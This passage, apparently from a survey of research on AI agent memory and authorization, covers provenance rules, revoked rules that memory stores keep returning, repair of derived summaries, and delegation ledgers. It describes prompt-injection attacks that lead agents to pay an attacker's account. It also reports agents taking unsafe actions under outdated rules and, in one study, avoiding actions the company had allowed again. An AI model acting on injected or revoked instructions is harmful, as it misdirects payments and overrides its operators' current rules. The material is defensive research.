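*MemLineage* tested a related idea, applied when the agent acts. Each argument of a tool call has a rule limiting which kinds of source may supply it. The recipient of a payment, for example, may come from a trusted bill or a new request from the user, but not from an outside to-do list. If the agent proposes an attacker's account and a trusted bill contains a different one, the runtime substitutes the account from the bill and makes the payment. In a test of 13 scripted actions that mixed trusted and untrusted material, these rules blocked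 every value from the attacker, and nine actions were still completed. None were completed under a rule that refused every action with untrusted text in the context.

The nine successes depended on having a trusted value to substitute. In the paper's AgentDojo tests, that value came from the benchmark's own answers, used in place of records such as an invoice obtained directly from a bank. Alice's agent has only the emailed invoice, so it would have to refuse the payment. The attacker can still influence any argument that has no rule, such as the message sent with a transfer.

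### Endorsing a summary or a single value

Endorsement can recover tasks that labels would otherwise block. Garby and colleagues tested RANDORI, an agent written in LLMbda, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Its planner may include endorsements in the program it writes, but only before the program reads any outside data. With Qwen3.7-plus, RANDORI completed 36 of 48 attack-free runs, compared with 30 when it couldn't endorse. CaMeL with its policy checks on completed 18 of 48 with each of the two models they tried.

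RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the plan had no step that the attacker could misuse, so two successes in the remaining 423 runs is the more informative figure. Both successes came from the same combination, in which the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The program endorsed what it read and paid the attacker. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but the task also failed when the file had not been altered.

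Alice could make the same mistake by endorsing her weekly summary. She can check that each sentence sounds right, but she can't see what the model left out, and she may not remember whether Acme's account ended in 5521. Her approval would also cover every sentence, including any that affect actions she isn't thinking about.

She can check a single value more reliably. If she calls Acme and confirms the account number, the runtime can endorse that field and leave the rest of the summary untrusted. Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsing a value this way can't turn a secret into public data, so the account number stays private.

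A program could check the number against a register of approved suppliers. Like a declassifying view, this check is fixed code that an auditor can read. It would still accept any number on the register from an attacker, perhaps that of another supplier or an old Acme account that nobody had removed.

The agent may have copied the account number into other summaries before Alice confirms it. If each summary has only a label, the runtime can't determine whether it is untrusted only because of the account number or also because of something else the model read. If the runtime also has a record of each summary's ancestors, it can check. A summary based on Alice's notes and the confirmed number could then become trusted, while one that also drew on the rest of the invoice would stay untrusted.

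## Does marking a memory as revoked stop an agent from acting on it?

If Alice confirms Acme's account number and Acme changes banks a month later, the number keeps its trusted label but is no longer right. Company rules also go out of date. Suppose Alice's employer replaces the rule "Payments need 1 approver" with "Payments over $1,000 need 2 approvers". Both rules should have a trusted label because both come from the employer, but the agent should follow only the new one.

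Many memory systems use soft revocation, which marks the old record invalid but keeps it. An auditor can then find out what the agent knew on a given day, and a mistaken update doesn't destroy the old record. But the mark can stop the agent from acting on the record only if some part of the system checks it when the agent searches its memory. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested whether five memory systems make this check.

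### An old rule next to its replacement

Shen and colleagues put two contradictory records in each store, an old one that permits a harmful action and a replacement that forbids it. In one scenario, the old rule lets a single reviewer approve a software release. In others, it lets staff send personal data to outside vendors or one operator transfer up to $1,000,000. A user then asks an ordinary question about the subject, the store returns the closest records, and the agent chooses between a safe and an unsafe action. The agent sees only the text of the records, while their dates and revocation marks stay in the database. The paper describes this as the standard way to build such an application.

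The study tested nine models from six vendors on nine scenarios, running each combination ten times. It filled the stores in two ways. Direct insertion wrote both records in the system's own format and marked the old one as revoked where the format allowed it. Indirect insertion supplied ordinary text explaining that one rule had replaced the other, so the system had to infer the revocation.

| System | Direct insertion | Indirect insertion |
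|---|---|---|
| Graphiti | Returned the old rule together with its mark | Marked the old rule in 4 of 9 scenarios |
| Mem0 | Hid the old rule, unless the researchers switched off a filter | Kept both rules and marked none |
| LangMem | Deleted the old rule | Kept both rules and marked none |
| Cognee | Deleted the old rule | Kept both rules and marked none |
| Zep | Not possible | Marked the old rule in 6 of 9 scenarios, but did not show applications the mark |

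With indirect insertion, Mem0, LangMem and Cognee never recorded the revocation, so a later check could not detect it. Zep recorded it in most scenarios but left the mark out of its search results, so an application using Zep could not filter out revoked rules. Graphiti returned the mark, but its default search did not filter on it, so the application had to request only valid records.

Shen and colleagues state in their abstract that no system enforces revocation by default. This is true for rules supplied as ordinary text, but Mem0's default filter did hide rules that already had an expiry mark. The researchers had to turn the filter off to make Mem0 return those rules. When they did, changing one true-or-false setting and none of the data, the agent went from safe to unsafe in 39 of the 81 combinations of scenario and model, and never from unsafe to safe.

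### How often agents followed the old rule

The main results come from direct insertion on Graphiti and on Mem0 with its filter off. On both, the search returned the revoked rule in all 81 combinations and ranked it above its replacement. These combinations cover only nine different questions, because the search doesn't depend on which model reads the results. The ranking also depends on wording. The old rules tended to be more absolute than the new ones, with phrases such as "must be blocked" instead of "are monitored", and the similarity search ranked the more absolute version higher. The order might be different if the new rules were the more absolute ones.

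Agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials, or 43.1 percent. The rate was 44.2 percent on Graphiti and 42.1 percent on Mem0. When the revoked rule was absent from the context, no agent took the unsafe action in any of 2,430 trials.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Grok-4-Fast chose the unsafe action least often, in 15 percent of its trials, and Gemini-2.5-Flash most often, in 60 percent, although both belong to the study's cheaper "efficient" group. GPT-5.5 chose it in a third of its trials. Even a more capable model can't work out which of two undated rules is newer if the text doesn't indicate it.

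Agents took the unsafe action in 81 percent of trials in the four scenarios where the developer's instructions did not mention it, and in 12.9 percent of trials in the other five, where the instructions explicitly forbade it. Most of the failures in the second group came from one scenario about deleting backups, whose instructions allowed an exception with written approval. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much an explicit prohibition helps.

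The 43 percent figure applies to stores where somebody has correctly marked the old rule as revoked and the search returns it anyway. When Graphiti had to process ordinary text, agents took the unsafe action in 81 of 810 trials (10 percent). On Zep, they took it in 364 of 810 (45 percent). These figures don't measure how often this happens in real deployments, because the researchers wrote every scenario to include a conflict.

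### Remedies before and after the search

Shen and colleagues tried several remedies on the same two systems:

| Remedy | What it does | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent sees everything the search returns | 43.1% |
| Prompt instruction | Asks the model to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| Output filter | Blocks a chosen action that conflicts with current policy | 18.1% |
| Store-level filter | Searches only records without a revocation mark | 0 of 1,620 |

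The prompt instruction helped little because the model's input did not indicate which fact was superseded. With Gemma-3-27B, the rate even rose from 38.9 to 43.3 percent. The experiment did not test showing the model the mark, for example by adding "revoked on 12 March" to the old rule. That would supply the missing information, but the model would still have to act on it correctly.

The researchers gave the output filter the text of the revoked rules, which it would not have in practice. Even with this advantage, it let through almost half as many unsafe actions as occurred with no defense. The store-level filter needs no judgment from a model because it compares one field in the database, as IFDB does with a row's label. But it works only if the memory is marked correctly and the application uses the filter for every search.

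In a further test on Graphiti, three agents shared a store. One carried out a task, one reviewed what the policy required, and one planned the next request. The reviewer asked its own question without seeing the first agent's proposal. When the first agent chose the unsafe action, the reviewer chose it too in 341 of 354 runs, because its own search also returned the revoked rule. With the filter on every search, none of the three took an unsafe action in 810 runs. If an application filtered only the first agent's searches, the reviewer could still retrieve the revoked rule and choose the unsafe action.

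### A guard between the agent and its store

Some stores show no mark, or never make one. Shen and colleagues therefore built a guard that sits between the agent and any memory system and examines the search results before the agent sees them. It works in two stages:

1. It withholds every record that the store has marked as revoked.
2. It compares the remaining records in pairs. If two of them appear to contradict each other and both have dates, it withholds the older one. If it can't tell which is older, it keeps both and reports the conflict to the application.

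To decide whether two records *x* and *y* concern the same subject, the guard calculates

|W(x) ∩ W(y)| / min(|W(x)|, |W(y)|)

where W is the set of meaningful words in a record, reduced to their stems. The result must be at least 0.45. The records must also oppose each other, for example by containing different quantities or a pair of antonyms. "Payments need 1 approver" and "Payments over $1,000 need 2 approvers" share most of their words and have no quantity in common, so the guard treats them as contradictory.

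When dates were missing, an earlier version of the guard used the order of the search results to judge which records were newer. But results are ranked by similarity, not age, so on a store without dates the guard withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, and the share of unsafe actions rose from zero to 100 percent. The later version withholds a record only if it has evidence that the record is out of date. Once it has removed 60 percent of the results, it also stops withholding records for contradictions, since so many apparent conflicts probably mean that the contradiction test is wrong.

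Where the store provided marks, agents took no unsafe actions under either the guard or the store-level filter, as expected, because the guard's first stage reads the same field as the filter. Its second stage is more useful for rules that the system extracted from ordinary text. On Mem0, it reduced unsafe actions to zero, from 5 or 24 of 810 under the store-level filter, depending on Mem0's setting. On Zep, it reduced them only from 364 to 315. Zep splits a rule into several records and revokes some of them, and the guard caught 4 of the 14 revoked records.

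The guard can also hide rules that are still in force. With Mem0's own filter off, the guard withheld 6 of 24 current facts that Mem0 had extracted from text. On Cognee, agents took slightly more unsafe actions with the guard (53 of 810) than without it (44), because the guard wrongly treated other pairs of records as an old rule and its replacement. A company could reasonably accept some missing facts in exchange for fewer unsafe payments, but the guard can cause an unsafe payment if the missing fact is the rule that forbids it.

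### Genuine records that no longer apply

A provenance check identifies where a record came from. In an attack on memory, the attacker writes the harmful record or gets the agent to write it, so the record's origin can reveal the attack. Here the employer wrote both rules, and the old one was legitimate when it was issued. It therefore passes every check: a signature on it is genuine, its integrity label is correct, and a complete record of its history leads back to an authorized person.

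Shen and colleagues call the missing check retrieval-time validity: when the agent reads a record, it tests whether the record is still in force. The version check in EROS was similar, but the kernel ran it every time a program used a key, and the program could not skip it. Any developer can switch off Mem0's filter, and Zep does not expose the result of its comparison.

Even a store that always checks validity would protect less than the EROS kernel did. Suppose the agent retrieves the old payment rule at 10:00, the employer revokes it at 10:05, and the agent makes a payment at 10:10. The rule was valid when the agent read it and is still in the model's context, so the model can act on it without contacting the store again. An EROS key would have stopped working at 10:05, but the retrieved rule is more like text that a program had already read through the key, which revocation did not affect.

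The trusted runtime could check again at 10:10, just before the payment. It would need the current rule in a form that code can apply, such as a count of the approvals for each payment. The agent's memory of the rule would then no longer determine whether the payment goes through. A general list of dangerous actions is not enough. Shen and colleagues gave agents simulated tools and added a guardrail that refused dangerous shell commands. Agents used a dangerous tool in 62 of 360 runs, the same number as without the guardrail, because the old rules also led them to actions not on its list. Filtering the search reduced this to 8 runs.

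### Deciding which memory a new one replaces

A store can mark a record as revoked only if it can tell that a new record replaces the old one. To detect this, *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) stores each memory as a subject and a value. It calls the subject a "conflict key", a term unrelated to the keys in KeyKOS. For example, the subject could be "number of approvers for payments" and the value 1 or 2. Two memories conflict if they have the same subject but different values. TEPA moves the losing memory to an archive that auditors can read but ordinary searches ignore.

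TEPA's default rule does not revoke a memory at the first contradiction. It counts the observations that support the memory, *s*, and those that conflict with it, *f*, and estimates the probability that it is still valid as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA archives a memory with at least five observations if *q* falls below 0.3. A memory with ten supporting observations would need 25 contradictions for *q* to fall that low, so TEPA also has a faster test. Once a memory has at least three recent cases, TEPA archives it if it succeeded in less than 34 percent of them.

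This works better for facts that an agent learns by trial and error, such as which program opens a certain type of file, than for an employer's decisions. When the employer replaces the payment rule, the agent should not have to make several wrong payments before it stops following the old one.

Zhou and colleagues compared TEPA with a memory that keeps everything and with no memory at all, on a series of tasks in which the correct tool changed partway through. Right after the change, TEPA succeeded in 95.0 percent of tasks, compared with 30.9 percent for no memory and 21.0 percent for the memory that kept everything. The results were nearly the same when the tasks involved real files. Without revocation, TEPA succeeded in only 21.1 percent, so the improvement came from archiving the old entries.

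These tests used a fixed program in place of a language model and gave TEPA the correct subject for each memory. When 20 percent of the subjects were corrupted, TEPA's success rate fell to 77.7 percent. A memory written in prose often doesn't have an obvious subject. "Payments need 1 approver" and "Finance signs off on large transfers" may conflict, but a system that files them under different subjects will keep both.

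In a test with changing user preferences, a version of TEPA that tried out new memories before using them did no better overall than an agent with no memory. TEPA also did worse on some harder questions than a memory that kept everything. When the answer required combining several facts, TEPA got 4 percent right, compared with 8 percent. On very long histories, it got none right, compared with 35 percent. Revocation removes outdated entries, but it doesn't help the agent find and combine the ones it needs.

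### A revoked rule that is already in a summary

All of these remedies act on the old rule itself. But an agent may have used the rule to write something else before anyone revoked it. Suppose this happens at Alice's company:

1. On 3 March, the agent stores "Payments need 1 approver."
2. On 10 March, it combines this rule with two of Alice's notes and writes a summary: "Alice can settle Acme's invoices on her own. She does this on Fridays."
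3. On 12 March, the employer introduces "Payments over $1,000 need 2 approvers", and the store marks the old rule as revoked.
4. On 13 March, Alice asks the agent to settle Acme's invoice for $1,200.

The store-level filter hides the old rule but returns the summary, which nobody has marked as revoked. The agent now has both the summary and the new rule in its context, and it may decide that the summary describes an exception for Alice. The guard doesn't prevent this, because the summary and the new rule share no meaningful words. Their score is therefore zero, and the guard doesn't treat them as about the same subject.

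A more explicit summary could make the guard do harm. Suppose the agent rewrites its summary on 17 March, using the previous version, as "Payments to Acme need 1 approver, Alice." The guard would recognize a conflict with the new rule. But the summary now has the later date, so the guard would withhold the new rule and keep the summary. (This follows from the guard's procedure; the paper does not test it.)

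Shen and colleagues tested a closely related case on Graphiti, in which an agent acted on a revoked rule and then recorded its decision in the store. When the researchers saved this record directly, the store treated it as current. They then gave new agents related tasks with the store-level filter on. These agents took the unsafe action in 71.6 percent of runs on the first task and 83.1 percent on the third. Without such records, the same filter had reduced the rate to zero.

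Graphiti's normal process for saving text made this much less common. It stored only 43 of 358 such decisions and automatically marked 21 of those as superseded. But in 19 of the 22 runs where an unmarked record remained, the next agent took the unsafe action despite the filter. An application that logs its agents' decisions is closer to the direct test, because it saves the decisions itself instead of relying on Graphiti's process to store them.

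### Links that agents don't follow

If the summary links to the old rule, the agent could follow the link before acting and discover the revocation. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, tested whether agents do this when they can check only some of their memories.

In his main scenario, an agent inherits six one-line memories about a business and may look up the sources of two of them. One memory, based on a record from day 31, is a warning that a targeted discount lost customers and that the company must not repeat it. A newer record withdrew the prohibition on day 68, but nobody updated the memory. On day 76, the agent chooses which sources to look up. If it picks the warning, it receives both records. On day 79, after a competitor cuts prices again, the agent decides what to do.

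In the first run of 1,800 episodes, the six models looked up the source of a remembered prohibition in about 20 percent of cases. When the memory contained a neutral statement instead, they looked it up in 67 percent. When the prohibition had been withdrawn, they still followed the old memory in 116 of 150 episodes (77.3 percent). The rate was 74.7 percent both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier.

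Agents that saw the correction almost always followed it. In the first run, all 32 agents that looked up the right source made the decision that matched the current record, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not look it up. When the researcher replaced one of the agent's two choices with the right source, matching decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across ten other models, the same change raised matching decisions from 92 to 247 out of 250.

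Agents checked the warning in 88.7 percent of cases when they could look up four sources, compared with 17 percent when they could look up two. Showing them the date of each source's latest record did not clearly help. In another test with two lookups, adding one sentence that told agents to prefer memories stating a limit on one of the possible actions raised the number of matching decisions from 16 to 150 out of 150. However, the outdated prohibition in that test applied to the action that the situation made tempting. The added sentence might send an agent to the wrong memory if the outdated one were a permission, like Alice's summary.

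The agents in these scenarios were also too cautious, since they avoided an action that the company had allowed again. Nakayashiki wrote the six-memory stores himself and makes no claim about how often real memories go out of date in this way. But the results are a good reason not to rely on the model to choose which links to follow. Ordinary code could look up the revocation mark of every source behind every retrieved memory. It would need only the mark, not the text, so the limit of two sources would not apply.

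### Withdrawing everything that came from the old rule

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, propose code that acts when the revocation happens instead of waiting for the next search. Using ancestry links like those in MemLineage, the code finds everything that depends on the revoked record, directly or through other memories. In the payment example, it would proceed as follows:

1. It withdraws the old rule, the summary and anything the agent wrote from the summary, so that no search can return them.
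2. It has a model write a new summary from the material that is still valid, which consists of Alice's two notes and the new rule.
3. It checks the new summary.
4. It makes the summary available only if it passes the check and every repaired memory it draws on has passed too.

Withdrawing first means that the agent briefly has no summary at all, but it can't act on the old one while the repair is running. Rebuilding everything could be expensive, so Zhao and colleagues select the repairs that maximize

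Σ (wᵢ − λcᵢ)

where *w* is the value of a repaired memory, *c* is the cost of repairing it, and λ sets how much cost matters. Choosing one repair also requires choosing every other repair it depends on. With λ = 0.3, a summary worth 1 that costs 6 to rebuild scores −0.8 and isn't worth repairing by itself. If a report worth 5 that costs 1 depends on it, the two together score 3.9, so the system rebuilds both.

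In the MemoRepair tests, six existing memory systems, including Mem0, Zep and A-MEM, still offered between 69.8 and 94.3 percent of the affected memories after a deletion, correction or change of interface. More than 92 percent of the agents' later actions used invalid information. MemoRepair reduced both figures to zero by design, because it withdraws everything its links lead to and the researchers gave it a complete set of links. As in MemLineage, a missing link would have left the summary in use.

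The repairs recovered only part of what the system had withdrawn. On tasks from ToolBench, a collection of tool-use problems, MemoRepair restored 22.4 percent of the repairable memories after a deletion and 45.1 percent after a correction. On MemoryArena, a benchmark of longer tasks, it restored 5.1 percent after a deletion, because most of the affected memories could not be rebuilt without the deleted one. The repairs took 57 to 76 percent as much work as attempting every repair.

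These withdrawals would affect long-lived summaries most. Suppose a profile of Alice draws on 240 notes, and each note has a 1 percent chance of being revoked in a given week. The chance that at least one is revoked that week is 1 − 0.99²⁴⁰, or about 91 percent, so the system would have to withdraw and rebuild the profile almost every week. As with label creep, the problem grows with the number of sources.

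In the system Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *PACMI*, a memory that loses validity can also affect the validity of memories linked to it. The system distinguishes four states of validity and several types of dependency, and keeps outdated records as historical evidence. After an employer changes its payment rules, a system like this could keep a report of the old rules as an accurate record but treat an instruction to follow them as no longer valid.

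### Copies outside the memory store

A revoked instruction may also survive outside the memory store. *OBLIVION* (2026) deals with skills, procedures an agent can load and follow. After an operator removes a skill from the official list, the agent may be able to rebuild it from a file, an old transcript or a description of a tool. OBLIVION therefore searches six places and prepares a reversible deletion in each. If it can't prepare one of the deletions, it undoes the others so the operator doesn't mistake a partial removal for a complete one. Afterwards, it still lets the agent read material derived from the skill but checks whether that material is about to be used in a dangerous action.

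In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) write that a full recovery would have to include the original memory as well as summaries, search indexes, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans, shared files and outputs that have left the system. They found little evidence so far on repairing these descendants of the original memory, or on whether an agent stays safe once it starts learning again. Most of the work they reviewed concerns what enters the memory, what comes out of it, and how to block a harmful action.

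They also recommend saving the links between memories before deleting anything. If Alice's employer deleted the old payment rule first, it could lose the record of which summaries had used it. Chen and colleagues argue that anyone who claims recovery can claim it only for the descendants that have been found, and should list the places nobody could check. If Alice's agent had emailed its summary to Bob on 11 March, the employer could repair every copy in its own store, but it would have to list as unchecked Bob's mailbox and the memory of any agent that reads it.

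## What must be remembered about a grant so that a later revocation is decided correctly?

A note about an agent's permissions can be true today and still omit what the agent will need after a revocation. Suppose an administrator gives a manager the right to export customer data and to pass that right on. The manager passes it to an agent, and the agent then receives the same right a second time. In one world the second grant comes from the administrator, and in the other it comes from the manager again:

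| | Independent world | Dependent world |
|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | Administrator to manager | Administrator to manager |
| Grant 2 | Manager to agent | Manager to agent |
| Grant 3 | Administrator to agent | Manager to agent |
| May the agent export today? | Yes | Yes |
| May it export after the administrator revokes grant 1? | Yes | No |

The note "the agent may export customer data" is correct in both worlds, so no one can use it to decide what to do after the revocation. A fuller note about whose authority reaches whom would not help either, because in both worlds the administrator's authority reaches the manager and the agent, and the manager's reaches the agent.

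ResidualAuth (Choi et al., September 2026) combines a mathematical theory of such cases with a benchmark built from pairs of them. The theory determines how much a system must remember to decide every later request correctly, and the benchmark tests whether language models can do it.

### The answer depends on the revocation rule

Databases have kept records of grants since the 1970s. Griffiths and Wade, in *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System*, describe the method used in System R, an IBM research database. At first, only the person who creates a table can use it, and that person can then grant access to others. The database stores these grants as a graph, with an arrow from each giver to each recipient. Each arrow records when the grant was made and whether the recipient may pass the access on.

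Guarnieri and colleagues define SQL's cascading revocation using chains of grants that start with the administrator (or, for some views, the view's owner). The database discards every chain that contains the revoked grant, then keeps only the grants that still belong to some chain. Revoking grant 1 leaves the chain from the administrator directly to the agent in the independent world, but leaves no chain in the dependent world.

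System R's timestamps matter when a giver has received the same right twice. Suppose the manager receives the export right from one administrator at 9:00, passes it to the agent at 10:00, and receives it again from a second administrator at 11:00. If the first administrator revokes the 9:00 grant, the manager keeps the right but the agent loses it, because the manager's remaining grant was made after the manager passed the right to the agent. A database that checked only whether a chain of grants still linked the agent to an administrator would let the agent keep the right.

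Other rules give different answers. *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases* (Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia, 1997) adds noncascading revocation, which leaves in place the grants that the user losing access has made to others. Under that rule, the agent could keep exporting in both worlds. *Delegation Management Modeling in a Security Policy based Environment* (2013) distinguishes weak revocation, which removes only what the revoker granted, from strong revocation, which also removes grants from people the revoker outranks. If the administrator revoked the agent's own access in the independent world, the manager's grant would survive a weak revocation but not a strong one.

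*Technical report of "The Knowledge Base Paradigm Applied to Delegation Revocation"* (2019) points out that the right choice can depend on why someone revokes access. Grants made by a manager who changes departments may be good, while those made by a manager dismissed for fraud may not be. The record of a revocation therefore has to include the rule it follows. The two worlds above and the main ResidualAuth experiments use cascading revocation.

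### The residual authorization state

Choi and colleagues use the term residual authorization state for everything about past grants and revocations that could affect a future decision. Two histories leave the same state if no future sequence of events could make a request valid after one history and invalid after the other.

Let *L* be the set of valid histories, in which everyone was authorized to do what they did at the time. For a history *x*, the set of valid continuations is

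ρ(x) = { z : xz ∈ L }

where *xz* means history *x* followed by events *z*. Two histories *x* and *y* leave the same residual state exactly when ρ(x) = ρ(y). In the example, let *z* be "the administrator revokes grant 1, then the agent exports". This continuation is valid in the independent world but not in the dependent one, so the two worlds have different residual states.

A program that decides requests must distinguish these states. If its memory were the same after both histories, it would give the same answer to the same later request, and one answer would be wrong. The smallest memory that always gives the right answer therefore has exactly one setting for each residual state. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this is a standard result about automata. Their contribution is to apply it to delegation and count the states.

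### Forty-five hidden bits

Choi and colleagues use a chain of *N* recipients to show how much current permissions can hide. The administrator, v₀, grants a right to v₁, who passes it to v₂, and so on to v_N. There may also be shortcuts, extra grants that skip at least one recipient, such as one from v₂ to v₅.

Everyone in the chain already has the right, and everyone's authority already reaches everyone further along, so adding a shortcut changes neither. Each shortcut can be present or absent independently of the others. The number of possible shortcuts is the number of forward pairs minus the *N* links of the chain:

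N(N + 1)/2 − N = N(N − 1)/2

For *N* = 10, this gives 55 − 10 = 45 possible shortcuts. They can form 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, different sets, and today's permissions are the same for all of them. For *N* = 2, the only possible shortcut is the administrator's direct grant to the agent in the independent world.

All 45 bits must be remembered, because for each one there is some possible series of revocations whose correct outcome depends on it. For example, if all grants to v₅ from v₀, v₁, v₃ and v₄ are revoked, v₅ should keep the right if the shortcut from v₂ exists and lose it otherwise.

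A summary that loses some of this information must sometimes lead to a wrong decision. Suppose each of *m* shortcuts is present with probability ½, and a summary retains *b* bits of information about them. If a later request depends on one shortcut chosen at random, the average error rate is at least

h⁻¹(1 − b/m)

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the inverse is taken between 0 and ½. A summary that retains nothing leads to errors half the time. One that retains half of the information leads to errors at least 11 percent of the time. Reasoning for longer about the same summary can't lower this limit, but checking the original record can. The limit concerns information, not length, so a long summary can still omit the grant that matters.

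### How the requirement grows

Without revocation, the system only needs to know who has the right now, which takes one bit per person. With revocation, it may need to know about every possible grant between two people. The table gives the bits required for one right:

| Rule | Growth | 10 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants are permanent | N | 10 | 100 |
| Grants can be revoked, any number of grantors | N² | 100 | 10,000 |
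| Grants can be revoked, one grantor per recipient | N log N | About 32 | About 660 |

(With cascading revocation, the middle row is very slightly lower, because the system can delete a grant once its giver has lost all authority. If such grants instead stay dormant and can take effect again, as in the attack on the clinic's database, the system has to keep them.)

If each recipient can have at most Δ grantors, the requirement grows in proportion to NΔ log(eN/Δ). Each independent right needs its own record, so a system that manages several must meet the sum of their requirements.

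Allowing only one grantor saves memory but gives up a useful backup. When the administrator and the manager grant access independently, the agent can keep working if either one withdraws its grant. With a single grantor, one of those two revocations would always cut the agent off.

Even 10,000 bits is little more than a kilobyte, so a database can easily store the full record. An agent's memory, however, may not contain the information needed to decide a later revocation correctly. "The agent may export" seems to summarize grants 2 and 3 perfectly, so a model that shortens its notes has no obvious reason to keep both.

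### Do models use the right information?

In the main experiment, four open-weight models answered requests in 16 matched pairs of generated cases. Each case involved four delegated rights. The two cases in each pair ended with the same revocation and request but required opposite decisions. All the models received a 256-token extract that a fixed program had produced from earlier events. In some runs they also received a trusted decision on the current request, or a placebo decision that depended only on the request's wording.

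| Model | Extract alone | Extract and placebo | Extract and trusted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Gemma 4 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Ministral 3 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 |

A pair counts only if both answers are right, so a model that always answers "allow" is right in half of the individual cases but gets no pairs. The models may therefore have been right in some cases despite the low scores. The high scores show that the models could use a correct decision when given one, not that they could work it out from the grants.

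GPT-5.6 took a harder test with no trusted decision. With the full history, it got 30 of 32 pairs right, and both errors were refusals of permitted requests. With a 256-token extract, it got none right. The extract was identical for both cases in every pair, so no model could have used it to tell them apart.

Having the full history isn't always enough, though. When the four open-weight models had to answer from a full transcript without first writing out an analysis, none got more than 3 of 128 pairs right. The tasks and answer formats differed from those in the GPT-5.6 test, so the two results can't be used to compare the models.

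Models may also fail to request the trusted decision. In one test where the request was optional, Qwen3.6 with its reasoning mode on made it in only 24 of 64 cases. It answered all 24 correctly but got only 12 of 32 pairs right overall. In a later test that always supplied the decision, it got all 32 pairs right. The runtime should therefore always look up the current authorization rather than leave the lookup to the model.

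### When the model writes the memory

Choi and colleagues also had Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 maintain their own record of grants. Each model read 64 events in groups of eight and rewrote its memory after each group, without seeing the earlier events again. The memory could hold 1,024 tokens, and a correct record never needed more than 833. They then gave the model a new revocation and had it decide a request.

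The test had 96 pairs in three groups. Some grants had already ended before the final revocation, by direct revocation, a cascade or expiry, depending on the group. Qwen got 57 pairs right with its own memory and 94 with a correct ledger, while Gemma got 61 and 88.

A separate program checked whether the memories themselves were at fault. It loaded each one as a ledger, applied four possible revocations, one at a time, and checked the resulting decisions. All figures in the table are pairs, with 32 in each row:

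| Model and type of event | Correct with own memory | Correct with exact ledger | Memories that passed the check | Correct answers from those memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct revocation | 24 | 32 | 15 | 15 |
| Qwen, cascade | 19 | 30 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen, expiry | 14 | 32 | 13 | 13 |
| Gemma, direct revocation | 28 | 28 | 28 | 25 |
| Gemma, cascade | 18 | 31 | 0 | – |
| Gemma, expiry | 15 | 29 | 30 | 15 |

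Qwen often wrote a readable record that lacked a grant it would need later. When its memory passed the check, it almost always answered correctly.

After cascades, Gemma's memories often contained a grant without the earlier grant it depended on, so the program rejected all 32 pairs. When the program ignored the faulty entries, it decided 31 of the 32 pairs correctly, so most of the necessary information was there. After expiries, 30 pairs of memories passed, but Gemma answered only half of those correctly. These memories still listed expired grants with their correct end dates. A program can apply the dates reliably, but Gemma may have treated some of the expired grants as current.

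An agent can have every fact it needs in memory and still decide a revocation wrongly, so ordinary code has to make the decision as well as keep the record.

### What a hard gate changes

A hard gate works like the command gate that Bhattarai and Vu proposed, but it decides from the ledger of grants. Let *A* be 1 if the model proposes the action and *y* be 1 if the ledger permits it. The action takes place only if

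A · y = 1

Without a gate, it takes place whenever *A* = 1. In runs of 128 cases each, Qwen proposed eight forbidden actions without a gate and eight with one. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it.

The gate did not improve the model's judgment, and Qwen got no complete pairs right in either set of runs. A gate also can't help when the model wrongly refuses. In the independent world, an agent might remember that its manager has lost the export right, conclude that its own right has ended too, and never propose the export. The runtime could prevent this by giving the agent the current decision while it plans, then checking again before the export.

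If the ledger lacks a revocation, *y* is wrong and the gate lets the forbidden action through. Choi and colleagues did not test their design with an outdated ledger.

### The two worlds in a capability system

A copied KeyKOS key doesn't record who gave it, so if everyone held direct keys to the export service, inspecting the agent's keys couldn't distinguish the two worlds.

The revocable intermediaries described by Redell can record the difference through their connections. The administrator creates intermediary P for the manager, and the manager creates Q for the agent. The agent's second key leads to another intermediary, R:

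| | Independent world | Dependent world |
|---|---|---|
| Manager's key | P → export service | P → export service |
| Agent's first key | Q → P → export service | Q → P → export service |
| Agent's second key | R → export service | R → P → export service |
| After the administrator disables P | R still works | Neither key works |

When the administrator disables P, the system reaches the right decision in both worlds without a ledger or any knowledge of the history. The path behind each key already contains the dependency. (None of the KeyKOS or EROS papers gives this example, but it follows from how intermediaries work.)

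This works only if each grant is connected correctly from the start. If the administrator gave the agent a copy of the manager's key to P instead of creating R, the agent's supposedly independent access would end with the manager's. The agent also has to keep both keys. If it discarded R because Q seemed to serve the same purpose, it would lose its access in the independent world. That mistake resembles merging two grants into one note, but losing a key can't give the agent access it shouldn't have.

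Today's systems keep information about a grant in different places. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* explains that a certificate contains information about a permission, whereas opaque tokens and platform-enforced references only point to information stored elsewhere. It also warns that if a user pastes an access token into an agent's prompt, the agent can impersonate the user, which degrades the audit trail.

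Choi and colleagues add that in OAuth, a common system for giving applications access to an account, the standard for exchanging one token for another doesn't require a lasting link between the two. Whether revoking the first token also revokes the second depends on the deployment. In Vault, a program for managing secrets, revoking a parent token normally revokes its children, while an "orphan" token has no parent. The agent's third grant would be an orphan token in the independent world and a child of the manager's token in the dependent one.

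### What belongs in the ledger

For agents whose memory is text, the trusted runtime can keep the dependencies in a table. In the independent world, it would contain:

| Grant | From | To | Right | May pass it on | Depends on | Ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g1 | Administrator | Manager | Export customer data | Yes | None | No date |
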